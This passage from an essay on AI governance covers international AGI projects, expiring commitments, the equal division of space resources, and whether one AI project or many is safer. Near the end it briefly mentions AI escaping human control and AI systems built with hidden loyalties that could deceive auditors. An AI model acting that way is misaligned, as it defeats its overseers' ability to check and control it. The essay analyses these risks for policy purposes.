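The Netherlands and Japan supply equipment that advanced chipmakers can't easily replace, so the United States has some reason to listen to them. Their leverage would shrink if the United States built its own supply chain. In the 1960s, people expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, which made the promise of a later renegotiation believable. A lead in AI might grow instead, and Forethought acknowledges that the United States would then be less willing to give up control.

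The project would also exclude most of humanity from real power. Forethought admits that the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to get meaningful international control. The project could prevent one government from capturing the deliberating body, but nine governments acting together could still do so.

People outside government have some leverage over AI companies. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, want journalists, researchers and artists to bargain together over how these companies use their work, and to seek limits on what the companies do with the resulting systems. Competition authorities would have to confirm that such alliances don't break antitrust law. Bargaining could win useful concessions for now, but the leverage would disappear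 if AI companies no longer needed new human work.

### Commitments that expire

The interim agreement also guaranteed Intelsat's other members a chance to renegotiate. In Forethought's essay on improving the future, MacAskill recommends the same for major new laws and institutions, especially those that settle the rights of AI systems, the use of space or the governance of an AGI project. Each would expire after a set period unless people approved it again. Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution and law to expire after 19 years, because he thought the earth belonged to the living.

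An expiry date limits how long early holders of power can benefit from having moved first. It also makes agreement easier, since nobody has to accept a bad bargain forever. Legislatures and treaty members would have to include the date before they knew who would gain from the bargain, because the winners would later have strong reason to refuse one.

Twenty years could be far too long, however, if AI produces a century of technological change in ten years. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after the world has done a certain amount of computation. The law would then come up for renewal sooner if AI sped up change, but somebody would have to measure the world's computing honestly.

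People may also renew a commitment without much thought. The US Congress put expiry dates on 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. A faction that used its first term to gain control of the legislature, the army or the AI that advises voters would find renewal even easier to secure. The commitment period therefore has to be shorter than the time it takes to entrench a ruler, and nobody knows how long that will be.

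Expiry dates are much safer on grants of power than on protections against it. If a law that forbids anyone to claim other star systems is due to expire, the consortium only has to block its renewal and then launch its ships. If the consortium instead has a temporary licence to launch, its ships stay on the ground after the licence expires until others agree.

MacAskill also proposes temporary limits on taking resources in space. The sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so a company or country with a brief lead in rockets could outgrow everyone else without using force. An agreement could require international approval for large claims, perhaps only once the space economy reached 1 percent of Earth's. The United States would have to agree, and its present policy is very permissive towards private companies. MacAskill thinks governments might accept a clause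 about other star systems today because they don't expect anyone to reach those systems soon.

### Separate shares and separate reflection

All these proposals help enforce a collective decision. Another approach would reduce the number of questions that people have to decide together. In 2021, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed separating deliberation (learning, talking and working out what one wants) from competition (activities such as making money, campaigning and fighting wars).

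In Christiano's example, Alice and Bob disagree about the future and would like time to think. Rivals may overtake them if they stop to think, but continuing to compete may change what they value. With trustworthy AI, each could have an AI system earn money and provide protection while they thought at their own pace. Once they had made up their minds, they would tell the AI how to use its resources. Christiano had in mind at least ten years of thinking, perhaps a generation, although he wasn't sure people would have that long.

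This arrangement would be harder for a faction to capture because there would be no single assembly to pack. If the 60 percent who want to wait a century controlled 60 percent of the star systems, they could leave those systems untouched while the other 40 percent settled theirs. A majority couldn't silence a minority, and the groups could still make moral trades with one another. But each group would need AI that really served it, and defence would have to be easier than attack. If attackers could easily seize distant star systems, a group that was still deliberating might lose its share.

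The plan doesn't say how much Alice and Bob should start with. If today's owners of data centres kept their advantage, they could deliberate peacefully and still own nearly everything. The simplest remedy is to divide the resources of space equally among everyone alive. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars and Earth has about eight billion people, so each person would get about 12 stars.

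Countries with rockets would have to agree to divide the resources in space equally, and most of today's rich would have to accept the same share as everyone else. They might agree because even a tiny fraction of those resources would be worth more than anyone now owns. But the shares might not stay equal. In 1992, Russia began giving its citizens vouchers they could exchange for shares in state companies, and many people sold theirs cheaply. The consortium could offer people medicine or a house today in return for 12 stars they never expected to see. Banning sales until people have had time to think would help, but somebody would have to enforce the ban.

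An equal division among the living also leaves out everyone who comes later. A child born the next day would depend on the parents' generosity, and an only child might inherit 24 stars while each child in a family of six inherited four. Giving every new person a share would be fairer to children, but a group could increase its holdings by having more children. The same rule would be disastrous if it covered AI systems or digital copies of people, because whoever owned the most computers could create billions of claimants. Yet if some AI systems turn out to matter morally, a division among humans alone could leave them as other people's property. Owners could set some shares aside for future people and AIs, but trustees would have to manage those shares, and a faction could try to choose the trustees.

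Groups with secure shares could still harm one another. One could threaten to create suffering on its own stars unless another paid it not to, so the groups would need some common laws and a way to enforce them. They could also try to manipulate one another. Christiano, who had no fully satisfactory solution to this, considered letting groups deliberate separately, but they would lose the chance to learn from one another and might be enemies when they met again.

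Competition could also reveal who was going to win before Alice and Bob reached an agreement. Before knowing the winner, both would have promised to treat the loser decently, but the winner has less reason to make that promise afterwards. Christiano suggested making a quick minimal agreement at the start and working out the details later. This risk is one reason to settle some rights early, even if most other questions can wait.

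Wei Dai raised a different worry, that competition may be what keeps people's thinking from going badly wrong. A group with terrible habits of reasoning usually loses influence, but with a guaranteed share it could keep its mistakes forever. Dai thought failures of deliberation could easily destroy more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed about 20 percent and thought competition would prevent only some of that loss. Neither figure has much evidence behind it. Separate shares would at least confine some mistakes to the group that made them.

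### Is it safer to have one project or many?

The main objection to spreading control of AI is that it could get everyone killed. An AI that helps a small country resist a superpower might also help a terrorist design a virus. If many developers have similar systems, each has a reason to skip safety tests to keep rivals from getting ahead, and spies have more places to steal from. A single project with a large lead could pause for several months if it found something alarming. A fair division of votes among people also wouldn't matter if the AI escaped human control.

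Suppose, using invented numbers, that a single project has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by accident and a 20 percent chance of capture by a faction. Five independent projects with the same accident risk have a 9.6 percent chance of at least one catastrophe. If having five projects reduces the chance of capture to 4 percent, spreading control looks safer overall. But if racing raises each project's accident risk to 6 percent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 27 percent, and the single project looks safer. This comparison treats capture and catastrophe as equally bad, which many people would dispute because some societies might recover from capture but none could recover from extinction.

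People who favor several AI projects reply that a single project would be very hard to check. Forethought's coup researchers point out that nobody outside it would know as much as its own staff about hiding loyalties in AI, or finding them. The project's auditors might rely on compromised systems. The army and the government would depend on one supplier, so one hidden loyalty could spread through both, whereas rival projects could test each other's AI. A single national project could also frighten other countries into racing harder, which would undo some of its safety advantage.

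Defenders of a single project answer that it doesn't have to belong to one country or keep everything secret. Courts, legislatures and allies could oversee it, and several companies could sell access to its models. Forethought's later plan for a multinational project is meant to combine a monopoly on the most advanced AI with limits on any one government. But a commenter on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* objected that it would be hard, perhaps impossible, for such a project to keep the technology from spreading, and thought this alone might make the project undesirable. If China did not join, the race could continue with fewer and larger competitors.

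Forethought's researchers differ somewhat on centralisation. The coup report recommends avoiding it unless other risks make it necessary, while the 2026 plan tentatively favours an international project with at least a short monopoly. Both could be right if the danger of losing control of AI turns out to be high. If that danger is low, the added risk of capture from centralisation is much harder to justify.

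Some powers can be spread more safely than others. If nine governments each receive a copy of a dangerous model, any of them could misuse or lose it, but a joint veto over the model's use requires no extra copies. Inspectors can likewise check a laboratory without taking copies of its weapons research. Shared vetoes and inspections therefore seem the safest forms of dispersal to start with. Shared vetoes can still cause paralysis, because a faction that benefits from the default outcome only has to withhold its consent. For example, if the ships are already flying, a rule that nine governments must agree before anyone stops them favors the consortium.
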